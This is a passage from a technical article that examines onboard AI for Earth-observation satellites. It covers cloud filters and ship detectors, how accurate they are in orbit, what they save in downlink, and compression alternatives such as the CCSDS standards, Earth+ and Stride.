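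ESA announced that month that the filtering worked, and published a mask in which colours show the probability of cloud across a tile. The network that scored 92 percent gives one answer per image, so it could not have produced this mask. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) lists two versions of CloudScout on PhiSat-1, one for classifying whole images and one for classifying pixels. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes the pixel version and calls AI a "reliable and accurate tool" for cloud detection on board, but its abstract gives no accuracy figure. The mission showed that a neural network could run on this chip in orbit and produce cloud masks, but the 92 percent score comes from a different version of the network, tested on altered Sentinel-2 images.

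### Cloud masks on OPS-SAT

OPS-SAT, an ESA CubeSat for testing new software, did return accuracy figures. On 22 March 2021 it ran the cloud detectors that Férésin, Kervennic and colleagues (2021) describe in *In Space Image Processing Using AI Embedded on System on Module*. The satellite's camera took ordinary colour pictures with 53 m pixels. The networks had to fit on a small FPGA, so the largest that flew had about 1,400 weights, a hundredth as many as the wildfire U-Net.

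Software cut each picture into 5,037 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Of the two networks, the CNN produced one output per patch, and the FCN produced one for each of 16 squares within the patch. The team also tried a formula, evolved by a genetic algorithm, that used a pixel's red, green and blue values and ran on an ordinary processor.

The team trained the models on 15 images from the satellite. An expert then labelled 23 new images without knowing the models' output, and the team picked 10 of them as a balanced test set. Precision and recall here refer to areas of cloud, not to whole images.

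| Model in orbit | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 76% | 37% | 4.4 s |
| FCN | 74% | 69% | 12.1 s |
| Evolved formula | 65% | 62% | 32.4 s |

About a quarter of the area the two networks marked as cloud was actually clear. These results look much worse than CloudScout's but aren't directly comparable. CloudScout judged whole images, most of them entirely cloudy or entirely clear, while the OPS-SAT models had to find the edges of clouds.

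An operator who only needs the total cloud cover can tolerate some of these mistakes, because missed cloud and falsely marked ground partly cancel out. Recall divided by precision gives the marked area as a fraction of the true cloud area. This ratio is 0.93 for the FCN, so its total is nearly right, but 0.49 for the CNN, which marks only about half as much cloud as there is. A fully overcast image has no clear ground to mark by mistake, so the CNN would mark only about 37 percent of it as cloud on average, and a satellite with a 70 percent threshold would send it. Quantization caused part of the problem. It rounded more than half of the CNN's weights to zero, and recall fell from 46 to 37 percent.

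IRT Saint Exupéry, the French research institute behind the experiment, reported follow-up results in the poster *Embedded cloud segmentation using AI* (2023). With 29 training images instead of 15, the FCN's precision rose from 75 to 85 percent and its recall from 70 to 77 percent. Correcting the images for differences in sunlight did not raise either score further (84 percent precision and 74 percent recall). The team measured these scores on the ground with images from the satellite. They also changed the test images, so some of the gain may come from an easier test.

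In the same poster, the corrected FCN had a precision of 84 percent on the satellite's type of FPGA and 68 percent on a Myriad X, a successor to the chip on PhiSat-1. Changing the hardware and conversion software doubled the share of area marked as cloud that was really clear, from 16 to 32 percent. An operator who moves a cloud filter to a new chip therefore has to measure its accuracy again.

### The cloud application on PhiSat-2

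ESA launched PhiSat-2 in August 2024 with several AI applications on board, including a cloud detector from the Polish company KP Labs. ESA's *AI for cloud detection* says the application can discard images in which clouds hide the ground, and that users can ask for a different threshold. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) describes a milder use, choosing which data to transmit first.

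The cloud detection application ranks images by cloud cover and by how the cloud is distributed. Two images may both be 40 percent cloud, one with a solid bank along its northern edge and the other with small clouds all over. The first is much more useful to someone mapping fields in the south. Other applications on the satellite can also use the cloud result. A ship detector, for example, can skip overcast scenes, which saves computing time on a satellite whose processing can take up to 45 minutes.

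In *Squeezing nnU-Nets with Knowledge Distillation for On-Board Cloud Detection*, Grabowski, Ziaja and colleagues (2023) describe the network built for this application, a U-Net with 450,000 weights. They trained it by distillation from a group of networks about 280 times larger and tested it on 872 Sentinel-2 images of northern Europe, altered to resemble PhiSat-2's. They scored its cloud masks with the Jaccard index, which is the area that both the network and the reference mark as cloud divided by the area that either marks, so a perfect mask scores 1.

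The network scored 0.70 for thick cloud and 0.47 for thin cloud. Distillation raised the thick-cloud score from 0.66 to match the large networks, but did not improve the thin-cloud score. The network took 12.2 seconds to process a scene 19.4 km across on a Myriad 2, with no loss of accuracy.

Grabowski and colleagues also tested how well such scores match human judgement. They showed 109 people pairs of cloud masks for 15 Sentinel-2 images, and about half of the answers favoured neither mask. For one image, 79 percent of participants rejected both masks. Those masks had still scored 0.89 and 0.94, apparently because the reference mask was itself poor. A difference of a few hundredths between two detectors' scores may therefore mean little in practice.

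Albani and colleagues presented the mission in March 2026 without giving the cloud application's accuracy in orbit. Its scores on altered images may not hold there. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (2026) reports that the satellite's first images differed so significantly from the simulated ones that the marine application's team postponed assessing its scientific value. KP Labs also relied on simulated images before launch, although ESA set aside time to adjust the applications in orbit.

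ESA had planned to transmit only the results of the onboard applications. During the first months in orbit, the team decided to give users the images as well, because developers could use them to train and improve their models, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025).

### Ice, snow and fog

Giuffrida and colleagues tested CloudScout on 24 difficult Sentinel-2 images, including scenes of salt lakes, snowy mountains and sea ice. It labelled 16 correctly. It flagged 2 of the 8 cloudy images and wrongly flagged 2 of the 16 clear ones, so half of the images it would have discarded were clear.

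Both of the good images that CloudScout rejected showed cloud and ice. One, of the Aral Sea, was only 35 percent cloud, but the network gave a 99 percent probability that the image was cloudy because it misclassified the ice as a continuation of the cloud. A stricter cut-off would not help much, since the network gave the same probability for a Greenland scene that really was cloudy. The other image, of Lake Erie, was 65 percent cloud, which is close to the cloud-cover threshold. CloudScout, which had not been trained on fog, also failed to reject a fog-covered image, but that mistake only wastes downlink.

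The table applies these rates to the day with 600 cloudy images out of 1,000.

| Filter | Dropped | Sent | Good images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Model in the worked example | 544 | 456 | 4 |
| CloudScout, rates from all 43,092 images | 503 | 497 | 7 |
| CloudScout, rates from the 24 difficult images | 200 | 800 | 50 |

The last row is based on very few images, and ordinary satellites don't photograph only ice and salt. It is a rough warning for missions that spend much of their time over polar regions.

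Larger networks also have trouble with bright ground. Grabowski and colleagues ran a group of networks with about 25 million weights on Landsat scenes. On the worst scene, which was mountainous, precision was 14 percent and recall 72 percent, so the networks marked five times as much cloud as there was. If 15 percent of such a scene were cloud, the networks would mark 75 percent of it as cloud, and a satellite with CloudScout's threshold would delete it.

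Snow and clouds are both bright in visible light, so they differ in little except shape and texture in images from a colour camera like OPS-SAT's. The FCN's main weakness was confusing the two. In shortwave infrared, most clouds stay bright while snow looks dark, but CloudScout used two blue bands and one near-infrared band, and PhiSat-2's camera stops at near-infrared. Engineers who want a reliable cloud filter over snow should therefore choose the bands before they build the camera.

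Giuffrida and colleagues suggest adding a thermal band, which shows the outlines of clouds clearly. HyperScout-2 has a thermal sensor, but CloudScout could not learn to use it from Sentinel-2 images, which have no thermal band. *Transfer Learning for Onboard Cloud Segmentation in Thermal Earth Observation (2025)* describes a cloud detector for thermal images from FOREST-2, a small satellite of the German company OroraTech. The detector's developers had only about 500 labelled samples from the satellite. Adding about 6,000 from Landsat raised the average F1 score for cloudy and clear areas from 0.850 to 0.877. Thermal images won't always distinguish clouds from ice, since ice at high altitude can be as cold as the clouds above it.

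Cloud detection is difficult even on the ground, where power and memory are plentiful. *CMIX-II* (Wevers, Skakun and colleagues, 2025) presents interim results from a comparison of 25 algorithms on Sentinel-2 and Landsat images. On expert-labelled pixels, the best algorithm reached 97.5 percent accuracy and the worst 35.5 percent. The top five all used deep learning, but two other deep-learning methods scored below 75 percent, lower than most of the conventional ones. Wevers and colleagues attribute the difference to training data and know-how.

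They also process a year of images of the same place to see whether an algorithm repeatedly marks the same spots as cloud, which a test on scattered pixels can't reveal. These repeated errors matter more in orbit than on the ground, because a filter that always mistakes a salt flat for cloud would keep that place out of the archive altogether.

### People who want the clouds

Some users want the images that a cloud filter deletes. Grabowski and colleagues note that clouds carry information about hurricanes, volcanic activity and climate change. In *Clouds Decoded*, Francis, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026) work out the properties of clouds from Sentinel-2 images, which show far finer detail than the kilometre-sized pixels commonly used to study large weather systems. KP Labs' *Boosting In-Orbit Cloud Detection with AI* (2024) also mentions climate and atmospheric scientists' growing interest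 in clouds, although the company's product is partly meant to remove cloudy images. An operator could set the rule for each request, so that the satellite drops overcast images of farmland but keeps those of a volcano.

People who study the land may also need cloudy images. Some methods reconstruct hidden land by combining several partly cloudy images of the same place, but they usually need too much computing power to run on board. Giuffrida and colleagues point out that a filter that keeps or drops whole images rules these methods out, because it deletes the clear parts along with the clouds. They propose painting only the cloudy pixels white, since plain white areas compress to almost nothing. The tile with 71 percent cloud would then reach the ground with its 260 km² of clear land intact, but people who study clouds would still lose the cloud data.

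## Sending detections and image crops instead of whole scenes

Cloud position, which PhiSat-2's cloud application takes into account, also matters on HYPSO-1, a Norwegian university CubeSat that can take many more images than the five or six it can send down each day. In *Onboard classification to guide capture downlink using the HYPSO-1 satellite*, Berg, Langer and colleagues (2024) point out that an image with 80 percent cloud can succeed if the clouds miss the target, while one with 5 percent cloud can be useless if they cover it. They had the satellite label every pixel as one of 11 surfaces, such as water, forest or thick cloud, and proposed sending an image only if it showed enough of the expected surface. The classifier was not yet reliable enough for this. In an image of Lake Erie, it labelled much of the land as sand when it was probably forest.

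A satellite can also search a scene for particular objects and send only the parts that contain them. Ships are a good test case because they cover little of the image. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much downlink this would save and how many ships it would miss. The team works at IRT Saint Exupéry, the institute behind the OPS-SAT cloud experiment, and prepared the paper for a workshop in October 2026. The figures are estimates because the team ran the detector on a board in the laboratory rather than on a satellite.

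### A ship detector trained on 68 scenes

The team used 68 scenes of harbours, busy coasts and canals from the satellite operator Maxar, with pixels of 30 to 70 cm. An expert marked all 23,739 vessels and sorted them into 43 classes. The average scene has 290 million pixels and takes up 1.3 GB before compression, the same as a scene in the first worked example. The number of vessels per scene ranges from 9 to 1,539, with an average of 349.

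The team cut the scenes into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 327 per scene, and roughly three-quarters contained no vessel. A detector trained on all of them would have learned mostly from water and quays, so the team kept every tile with a vessel and a random 30 percent of the empty ones. They also added tiles centred on individual vessels, to show the detector more examples of rare types and whole views of ships that the grid had cut in two. They limited these extra tiles in crowded places, to about 5 for a marina tile with 100 boats, because otherwise moored boats would have dominated the training.

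Goudemant and colleagues assigned blocks of neighbouring tiles to training, validation or testing, so their vessel detector trained on other parts of the same harbours it was tested on, photographed in the same light. Some vessels also appear in more than one subset, because the centred tiles can reach into a neighbouring block. The vessel counts for the three subsets add up to 27,213, almost 3,500 more than the scenes contain. Foulon and colleagues tested their wildfire model more strictly by keeping whole scenes apart. The vessel detector would probably score somewhat lower on a harbour it had never processed.

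The detector is YOLOX-S, a small model from a widely used family of object-detection networks. It draws a box around each vessel and labels the box with a vessel type and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the expert's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

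The team quantized the network and ran it on the VCK190 board that Foulon and colleagues used. The board took 17 milliseconds per tile, or 5.6 seconds for an average scene. Transmitting that scene at 200 Mbit/s would take 52 seconds. Processing the scene used 170 joules, about 149 of which the board would have used idling for the same time.

### Four ways of sending the result

Goudemant and colleagues compared four things that the satellite could send once it has its list of boxes.

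In metadata mode, the satellite sends one 9-byte record per detection and no image. The record holds the corners of the box, the vessel's type, the confidence score and the tile number. In crop mode, the satellite also sends a small image of each box with a margin of 32 pixels, or roughly 10 to 22 m. In tile mode, it sends every tile that contains at least one detection. In the fourth mode, selective coding, it sends the whole scene, with the crops at full quality and everything else heavily compressed.

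The table gives the results for an average scene with the quantized detector at a threshold of 0.10. The last column applies the volumes to the 96 GB a day from the first worked example.

| What the satellite sends | Volume per scene | Share of full scene | Vessels shown at full quality | Other vessels | Scenes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.004 MB | 0.0003% | None | 83% as a record, 17% lost | Millions |
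| Crops | 37 MB | 2.8% | 83% | 17% lost | 2,600 |
| Tiles | 374 MB | 28.7% | 98% | 2% lost | 257 |
| Selective coding, background compressed 4-fold | 353 MB | 27.1% | 83% | 17% in the background | 272 |
| Selective coding, background compressed 20-fold | 100 MB | 7.7% | 83% | 17% in the background | 960 |
| Full scene | 1,304 MB | 100% | 100% | None | 74 |

The volumes for crops and tiles depend first on how crowded the scene is. A perfect detector in tile mode would send 24.3 percent of the average scene, but anything from 5.9 to 60 percent of a particular one. The real detector misses some of these tiles and adds others that contain only false alarms:

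volume sent = volume for a perfect detector × share of it that the detector finds ÷ (1 − share of the sent volume that is false alarms)

The detector finds 93 percent of the tiles with vessels, and 21 percent of the tiles it sends have none, so it sends 24.3 × 0.93 ÷ 0.79, or about 29 percent, of all tiles. For crops, the same calculation gives 2.4 × 0.83 ÷ 0.72, or 2.8 percent.

In selective coding, the crops take up 2.8 percent of the original volume. The other 97.2 percent of the scene shrinks by the compression ratio, so at 20-fold compression the total is 2.8 + 97.2 ÷ 20, or 7.7 percent. The ratios of 4 and 20 are assumptions, and the team did not run a compression program. Ordinary lossless compression would already reduce the whole scene to between 33 and 40 percent, so the 4-fold version, at 27 percent, saves little more. The 20-fold version saves much more but leaves an average of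 0.6 bits for each 12-bit value in the background. The 17 percent of vessels that the detector missed are still sent as part of that background, but nobody has tested whether a person or a second detector on the ground could find a small boat there.

Metadata is by far the smallest product and the hardest to check. At this lower threshold, a quarter of the records are false alarms. The detector also misclassifies the type of about one in seven real vessels. If that error rate holds at this threshold, about 64 percent of the records describe a real vessel of the right type, and people on the ground have no image to check which ones.

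### What a missed vessel costs in each mode

Suppose a tile shows five boats at a jetty and the detector finds four of them. In metadata mode, the satellite sends no record of the fifth boat. In crop mode, it sends no picture of that boat unless the boat lies within the margin around one of the others. Goudemant and colleagues count every missed vessel as lost in crop mode, which is probably slightly pessimistic for crowded marinas. In tile mode, the fifth boat reaches the ground in full quality, because one detection is enough for the satellite to send the whole tile. In selective coding, the fifth boat arrives as part of the compressed background.

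Tile mode loses a vessel only if the detector misses every vessel in the tile. If the detector misses 17 percent of vessels, each independently, it will miss 17 percent of tiles with one vessel, 3 percent of tiles with two and 0.5 percent of tiles with three. In these scenes, tiles with vessels contain between four and five on average. In the test, the detector missed 7 percent of the tiles with vessels, but those tiles had few vessels each and held only 2 percent of the total.

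Each false alarm adds 9 bytes to the downlink in metadata mode and about 0.1 MB in crop mode. In tile mode, it adds nothing if the satellite was going to send the tile anyway, and 4.7 MB if the tile is otherwise empty. It can also help by making the satellite send a tile with real vessels that the detector missed.

Goudemant and colleagues suggest that a satellite send the metadata first, over a slow link that is available often, and the crops or tiles later during a ground-station pass, possibly on request from the ground. Operators can then still find a missed vessel until the satellite deletes the scene.

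### Quantization and the choice of threshold

Quantization lowered the ship detector's recall by almost eight points, compared with less than one point for the wildfire network that Foulon and colleagues quantized for the same type of board. The table shows the results on the test tiles at a threshold of 0.30, where the floating-point model had its best F1 score. The 1,596 vessels give 1,649 boxes to find because the grid cuts 53 of them, and each of those is counted in every tile it appears in.

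| At a threshold of 0.30 | Floating point | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Missed vessels | 267 | 394 |
| False alarms | 236 | 198 |

Precision rose slightly while recall fell, which suggests that the network had become more conservative. The 8-bit version gave a lower score to three-quarters of the vessels that both versions found. A boat that had scored 0.34 might now score 0.27 and fall below the threshold, although the network still put a box around it.

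Lowering the threshold brings many of these boxes back. At 0.10, the 8-bit detector misses about 17 percent of vessels, almost the same as the floating-point model at 0.30. Goudemant and colleagues therefore describe the loss as largely a shift in scores. Part of the loss is real, however, since a uniform shift would not have changed average precision, which covers all thresholds and fell from 86.1 to 81.4 percent.

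Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 increases false alarms from about one in seven detections to a quarter on the test tiles. The F1 score is slightly lower at 0.10 as a result, which would favor 0.30, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight even though missed vessels and false alarms have very different consequences here. If the satellite sends only crops and deletes the rest, nobody can recover a missed vessel, whereas a false alarm uses some downlink and someone on the ground can quickly dismiss it.

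Based on the published rates, lowering the detection threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 in crop mode recovers roughly 24 more vessels in an average scene and adds about 7 MB, or 0.3 seconds of transmission in the worked example. In tile mode, it recovers about 10 more vessels and adds about 70 MB. The detector raises around two extra false alarms for every vessel it recovers, so the lower threshold is worthwhile if missing a vessel is more than about twice as bad as sending a useless crop, as is surely the case for most ship surveillance. It would not be worthwhile if the link were so full that each false alarm displaced an image of a real ship.

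A cloud filter needs the opposite balance, because it deletes the images it flags, so the same threshold wouldn't suit both tasks.

### Open sea and raw images

Goudemant and colleagues measured the detector's errors on 894 test tiles, then applied those error rates to the tile and vessel counts of each of the 68 scenes rather than running the full selection on whole scenes. The test tiles were also more crowded than the scenes: 47 percent contained a vessel, compared with 24 percent of the tiles in an average scene. The percentages of volume and vessels are therefore best treated as orders of magnitude, as the team describes them.

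All 68 scenes show crowded waters. On open sea, the data volume would fall because most tiles would contain only water. Tile mode would lose more vessels, however, because a ship there is usually alone in its tile, so if the detector misses it, no other detection causes the tile to be sent. Goudemant and colleagues expect tile mode to lose about as many vessels there as crop mode, which means about 17 percent instead of 2.

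They call their savings conservative because open sea has few ships, but the saving would also depend on false alarms. By their figures, the detector raises a false alarm in roughly 8 percent of the tiles that contain no vessel. At that rate, a scene of empty ocean would still produce about 100 MB of tiles. A scene with 10 widely spaced ships would send about 8 tiles with ships and 25 without. Raising the threshold to 0.30 would halve the number of tiles sent without ships, but the detector would then miss about a quarter of the ships. The real false alarm rate could be much lower on open water, which has no quays or buildings to confuse the detector, or higher in rough seas. Harbour scenes can't show which, so an operator who wants to patrol the ocean needs to measure false alarms on ocean images before choosing a threshold.

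Empty images also waste computing time. In *Low-power ship detection in satellite images using Neuromorphic hardware*, Lenz notes that only 22.1 percent of the images in a well-known Airbus ship dataset contain ships. Lenz's design first runs a small classifier to decide whether an image contains a ship, then runs a larger network only on the images that pass. This saves power, but a ship that the classifier misses never reaches the larger network. The gain would also be small on a board like the VCK190, which uses most of its energy at rest.

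The ship study used images that Maxar had already corrected on the ground and sharpened by combining the colour bands with a more detailed black-and-white image. The team then rescaled the brightness of each scene using its darkest and brightest 2 percent of pixels. The team hopes to save storage as well as downlink by processing tiles as they come from the camera, but a satellite working this way would not have those brightness statistics until the scene was complete.

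The same institute's marine application on PhiSat-2, described in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, searches for algae, sediment and oil by flagging patches of water that differ from normal sea. The first real images were unfamiliar to the detector. It still separated sea from land fairly well, but it flagged large areas of normal sea, mostly as sediment. A satellite in tile mode would have sent much of that water to the ground, reducing or eliminating the downlink saving. The team later retrained the application on real images.

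Selecting only ships also deletes everything else in the scene, including things that other users may need, such as damaged buildings on the shore.

### A published test in orbit

The most detailed published measurement of object detection in orbit in 2026 comes from CogniSAT-6, the small satellite on which JPL tested its cloud-avoiding software. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares two passes over the same port and, on the second pass, sends data only for ships that have no match on the first. The team comes from Ubotica, which supplies the satellite's AI software, and from ESA.

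On the first pass, a network marks the ships in the raw image, and software calculates each ship's position, length and width. The satellite sends this list down through a relay satellite and keeps a copy. On the second pass, it makes a new list and leaves out ships shorter than 60 m and those outside the area that both images cover. It then scores every possible pair of old and new detections:

cost = distance ÷ 20 km + length difference ÷ 30% of the average length + width difference ÷ 30% of the average width

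Suppose the first pass finds a ship 200 m long and 32 m wide. The second pass finds one of 205 by 32 m, 400 m away, and another of 180 by 28 m, 100 m away. The first candidate gets a mismatch score of 0.10 and the second 0.80, so the first is the better match despite being farther away. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Further checks remove pairs that don't fit the overall shift between the two images, differ in size by more than 20 percent or lie more than 1 km apart.

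Castro Traba and colleagues tested the matching of ships between passes, first on the ground with seven pairs of images, then in orbit with three pairs containing 242 vessel data points. Precision and recall for matching were above 80 percent for all but one of the ten pairs. These scores don't cover the ship detector itself.

They also count a match as correct if it joins two different ships of similar size in a similar place, because the software can't tell such ships apart. The team used AIS, the radio system with which ships broadcast their identity, to check which pairs really were the same ship. On that stricter test, precision fell to one in three for some pairs of images. The satellite treats matched ships as stationary and sends nothing about them, so if one tanker leaves an anchorage and another of the same size takes its place, the change goes unreported. This is a problem for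 someone following a particular tanker, but not for someone counting the ships waiting outside a port.

Errors in position did more damage than errors in detection. For one pair of images of Port Said in Egypt, a poor position estimate put the shared area in the wrong place, so precision and recall were both zero. After the team removed the shared-area filter, the software found 9 of the 30 matches that AIS confirmed. Clouds hid most of the rest. Ships that don't broadcast AIS are the hardest to check, though the software matched one such ship across two passes over Dakar using only its size and position.

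### What companies have reported

Several companies have announced object detection in orbit without publishing a test set or a full count of errors. On 25 March, Planet's Pelican-4 imaging satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and ran a model on its Jetson Orin processor to find the aircraft (Planet, 2026). Planet reports "80% detection accuracy on raw imagery" and says it is still working on precision and recall.

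The 80 percent figure might mean that the model found 80 percent of the aircraft or that 80 percent of its detections were right, and Planet doesn't give the number of aircraft. If the model found 8 out of 10, its true recall could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If it found 40 out of 50, the range would be 66 to 90 percent. A test at a single airport also can't show how the model handles other backgrounds or weather. It does show that Planet can run a detector on uncorrected images from its own camera, which Goudemant and colleagues have not yet done with theirs.

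A day after Planet's test, Syntiant (2026), which makes low-power AI chips and software, announced with the satellite company Novi Space that its quantized models had detected ships and ground vehicles from low orbit. The models ran on Novi's onboard computer, which uses a Versal chip from the same family as the one in the ship study. The announcement doesn't give accuracy figures, the number of images or a measured downlink saving. SatNews reported that the satellite sent only the type and position of each object, but the companies' statement doesn't mention this. The companies say they can retrain and redeploy a model in less than 24 hours. That would help an operator whose detector does badly on real images, provided the new model is also properly tested.

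In *NOVI Demonstrates Real-Time Marine Vessel Detection On-Board Its SEED Payload* (2025), Novi Space had already reported detecting vessels from personal sailboats to container ships with a camera on the International Space Station. It said the first notice reached the ground in as little as 8 seconds. The company's sample images have pixels of about 3 m, so a 10 m sailboat would be about three pixels long, compared with 14 to 33 pixels in the Maxar scenes. The company doesn't give a detection rate for each size of vessel, which would be more informative than the range of sizes.

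Ubotica gives a figure of "90%+" for detection on its missions page but doesn't define it or describe a test. It also says that CogniSAT-6 sends a 200-byte message instead of a 3 GB file. A 200-byte message would hold 22 of the 9-byte records in the ship study, or fewer if each included the ship's size and heading, as Ubotica describes. This is enough for a stretch of open sea, but the study's average harbour scene, with 349 vessels, would need at least 3 KB. Ubotica has also announced a partnership with Novi Space under which it plans to run its models on Novi Space's satellites.

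## Better compression and faster links as alternatives

A satellite that sends only cloud-free images or crops of ships discards most of what it recorded. An operator who is short of downlink could instead compress whole scenes or send more data to the ground. Both options compete with onboard analysis for money, power and space on the satellite, and either could make some of that analysis unnecessary.

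### Lossless compression

Lossless compression shrinks a file so that ground stations can rebuild every pixel value exactly. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats, publishes two image compression standards, numbered 122 and 123.

CCSDS 122, described in CCSDS's *Image Data Compression* (2017), compresses one band at a time in two stages. The first, a wavelet transform, separates the broad pattern of the image from its fine detail. In a simplified version, two neighbouring pixels of 100 and 102 become an average of 101 and a difference of 2, and the encoder then repeats the step on the averages. The second stage writes the highest binary digit of every number first, then the next highest, and so on. Most differences are small, so their high digits are zeros and take up very little room. Compression is lossless if the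 encoder writes every digit, but it can stop early to produce a smaller file and a slightly inaccurate image.

*Image Data Compression* (2015), the companion report to CCSDS's compression standard, gives results for 30 test images. The 8-bit images shrank to an average of 3.82 bits per pixel and the 12-bit images to 5.72, both about 2.1 to 1. Two 16-bit images reached only 1.4 to 1. JPEG 2000, a more complex standard, made the 8-bit files about 4 percent smaller than CCSDS's did with similarly little memory. CCSDS accepted the larger files in return for simpler, faster hardware.

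CCSDS 123 compresses images from cameras with many spectral bands. The encoder predicts each value from neighbouring pixels and from the same spot in earlier bands, then stores only the prediction error. If it predicts 1,000 and the true value is 1,007, it stores 7. Neighbouring bands look alike, so most errors are small and get short codes.

The current version also allows small errors in the pixel values, up to a limit the operator sets. If the limit is 2, the encoder divides the prediction errors into groups of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 neighbouring values and stores only the group number. A prediction error of 7 falls in group 1, which covers 3 to 7. The decoder on the ground uses the middle value, 5, so the pixel becomes 1,005 instead of 1,007. In a review of the current version, Hernández-Cabronero, Kiely and colleagues (2021) measured compression ratios on 57 images from 14 instruments.

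| Images | Lossless | Error up to 1 | Error up to 2 | Error up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT-5 (lowest lossless ratio) | 1.55 | 2.21 | 2.74 | 4.22 |
| Landsat | 2.35 | 4.12 | 6.24 | 12.80 |
| M3 (highest lossless ratio) | 4.38 | 7.44 | 9.61 | 14.27 |
| All 57 images | 2.67 | 4.20 | 5.55 | 9.07 |

An error of one brightness level is a bigger loss in an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, than in a 12-bit image, which has 4,096. The compression ratios therefore don't correspond to the same image quality on every camera.

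Lossless compression is limited because every sensor adds random noise, which no program can predict, so better algorithms will not raise a compression ratio of 2 to 1 to 20 to 1. The standards are fast enough for real cameras, though. Hernández-Cabronero and colleagues cite a version of CCSDS 123 that handles 213 million values a second on a radiation-tolerant FPGA. At 16 bits per value, that is 3.4 Gbit/s, almost twice the rate at which Landsat Next would record.

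Ordinary lossless compression at 2.1 to 1 would let the satellite with a 96 GB daily budget send 155 scenes instead of 74. A perfect cloud filter multiplies the number of clear images by 2.5 when 60 percent of images are cloudy, so compression gains nearly as much without deleting any images. But many operators already have this gain. Landsat 8 and 9 compress their images by about 1.5 to 1, so a mission like that would gain only the difference by switching to a better method.

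### Sending only what has changed

A place usually looks much the same from one week to the next. Du and colleagues built Earth+ to send only the 64-by-64-pixel tiles that differ from an earlier image, called the reference. A tile counts as changed if its pixels differ from the reference by more than 1 percent of the brightness range on average, after software has corrected for differences in sunlight. In cloud-free images from Planet's satellites, about 20 percent of tiles had changed after five days.

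The saving depends on having a recent, cloud-free reference image. A single satellite's last cloud-free image of a place is 51 days old on average, and by then more than half of the tiles have changed. If the reference can come from any satellite in Planet's constellation, the average age drops to about four days. Ground stations therefore pick the newest cloud-free image and upload it to whichever satellite will pass over next.

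The uplink is slow, carrying about 19 MB in ten minutes at 250 kbit/s. Earth+ therefore uploads reference images at low resolution and leaves out the parts that the satellite already has, which shrinks them more than 10,000-fold. A low-resolution reference is enough to show which tiles have changed, and the satellite then sends those tiles at normal resolution.

Du and colleagues tested Earth+ on a ground server with two sets of images. On a year of Sentinel-2 images of 11 areas in Washington State, it reduced downlink use by a factor of 1.3 to 2 compared with the better of two rival lossy systems, at the same image quality. On Planet images the factor was 2.8 to 3.3, but those images show one small area over three months, and the team left out any with more than 5 percent cloud. Earth+ saved nothing at one snowy site in Washington and very little at another, because snow changes brightness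 as it ages and the system kept marking it as changed.

Earth+ also loses detail in the tiles it does send. At a forest site, a vegetation map made from its compressed images matched one made from lossless images on 91 percent of pixels. That is slightly better than the rival systems, but too rough to measure a few percent of forest loss.

Stride, which Sun and colleagues developed, needs no uplink because the satellite keeps its own earlier images as references. Software aligns the old and new images by matching landmarks, subtracts one from the other, and sets small differences to zero. The satellite sends the remaining differences. On daily images from Planet, Stride reduced the data to 22 percent of its original size, compared with 40 percent for lossless JPEG 2000 and 51 percent for CCSDS 121, an older general-purpose standard not designed for images.

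Sun and colleagues call this a lossless comparison because the rebuilt images scored 1.00 on average for similarity. That rounded average doesn't guarantee identical pixels, whereas the lossless modes of CCSDS 122 and 123 do. Stride also looks for change in only one band, usually red, so it would miss a change visible only in infrared.

The daily images came from a Planet product in which ground software has filled in cloudy areas, so successive images are probably more alike than raw ones. Stride sends any image with more than 25 percent cloud in full, which would remove much of the saving on raw images.

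In a simulation with ten ground stations, Stride raised the share of imagery delivered within a day from 30 to 88 percent. The improvement follows from the smaller files, since the satellite sends 34 percent of the original volume and 30 divided by 0.34 is 88. Delivery became up to five times faster, but Sun and colleagues found that speed did not increase in proportion to the saving in volume, because a smaller file still has to wait for a station.

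Stride needs enough storage for slightly more than one full cycle of images. Sun and colleagues consider this manageable because satellites can carry several terabytes of storage. They are probably right for a satellite that returns every day. But Landsat 9 returns every 16 days and takes about 750 images a day of 1 GB each, so it would need about 12 TB.

Both systems have a weakness that ordinary compression lacks. If the satellite misses a change, it sends nothing for that tile and the ground fills it in from the older image, so a newly flooded field looks dry, with no gap or blur to reveal the error. Earth+ limits this problem by occasionally sending a whole image, but at one test site this happened only twice in a year.

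### Compression for detection models

Lossy compression usually aims to make an image look right to a person, but a detection model may depend on differences that a person can't see. *FOOL* (Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three image classifiers. One set of photographs was compressed with a neural network. A second set had random noise added until it differed from the originals by the same amount on a standard measure. The classifiers lost much more accuracy on the compressed photographs, because compression removes information that noise only covers up.

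FOOL, the method developed by Furutanpey and colleagues, keeps the information that detection models need. A detector's first layers pick out edges, textures and colours, and later layers gradually discard whatever doesn't help with its own task. The researchers therefore trained a small encoder for the satellite and a decoder on the ground that reproduces the output of a detector's first layers, which the remaining layers then process. To support a different detector, the operator trains a new decoder on the ground and leaves the satellite unchanged. Another network can turn the same data back into an image for people to view.

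The team trained the encoder on one collection of aerial and satellite images and tested it on three others, which cover general objects, roads and disaster response. At the chosen setting, detection scores fell by less than one percentage point. The files were about half the size of those from the best earlier method of this kind.

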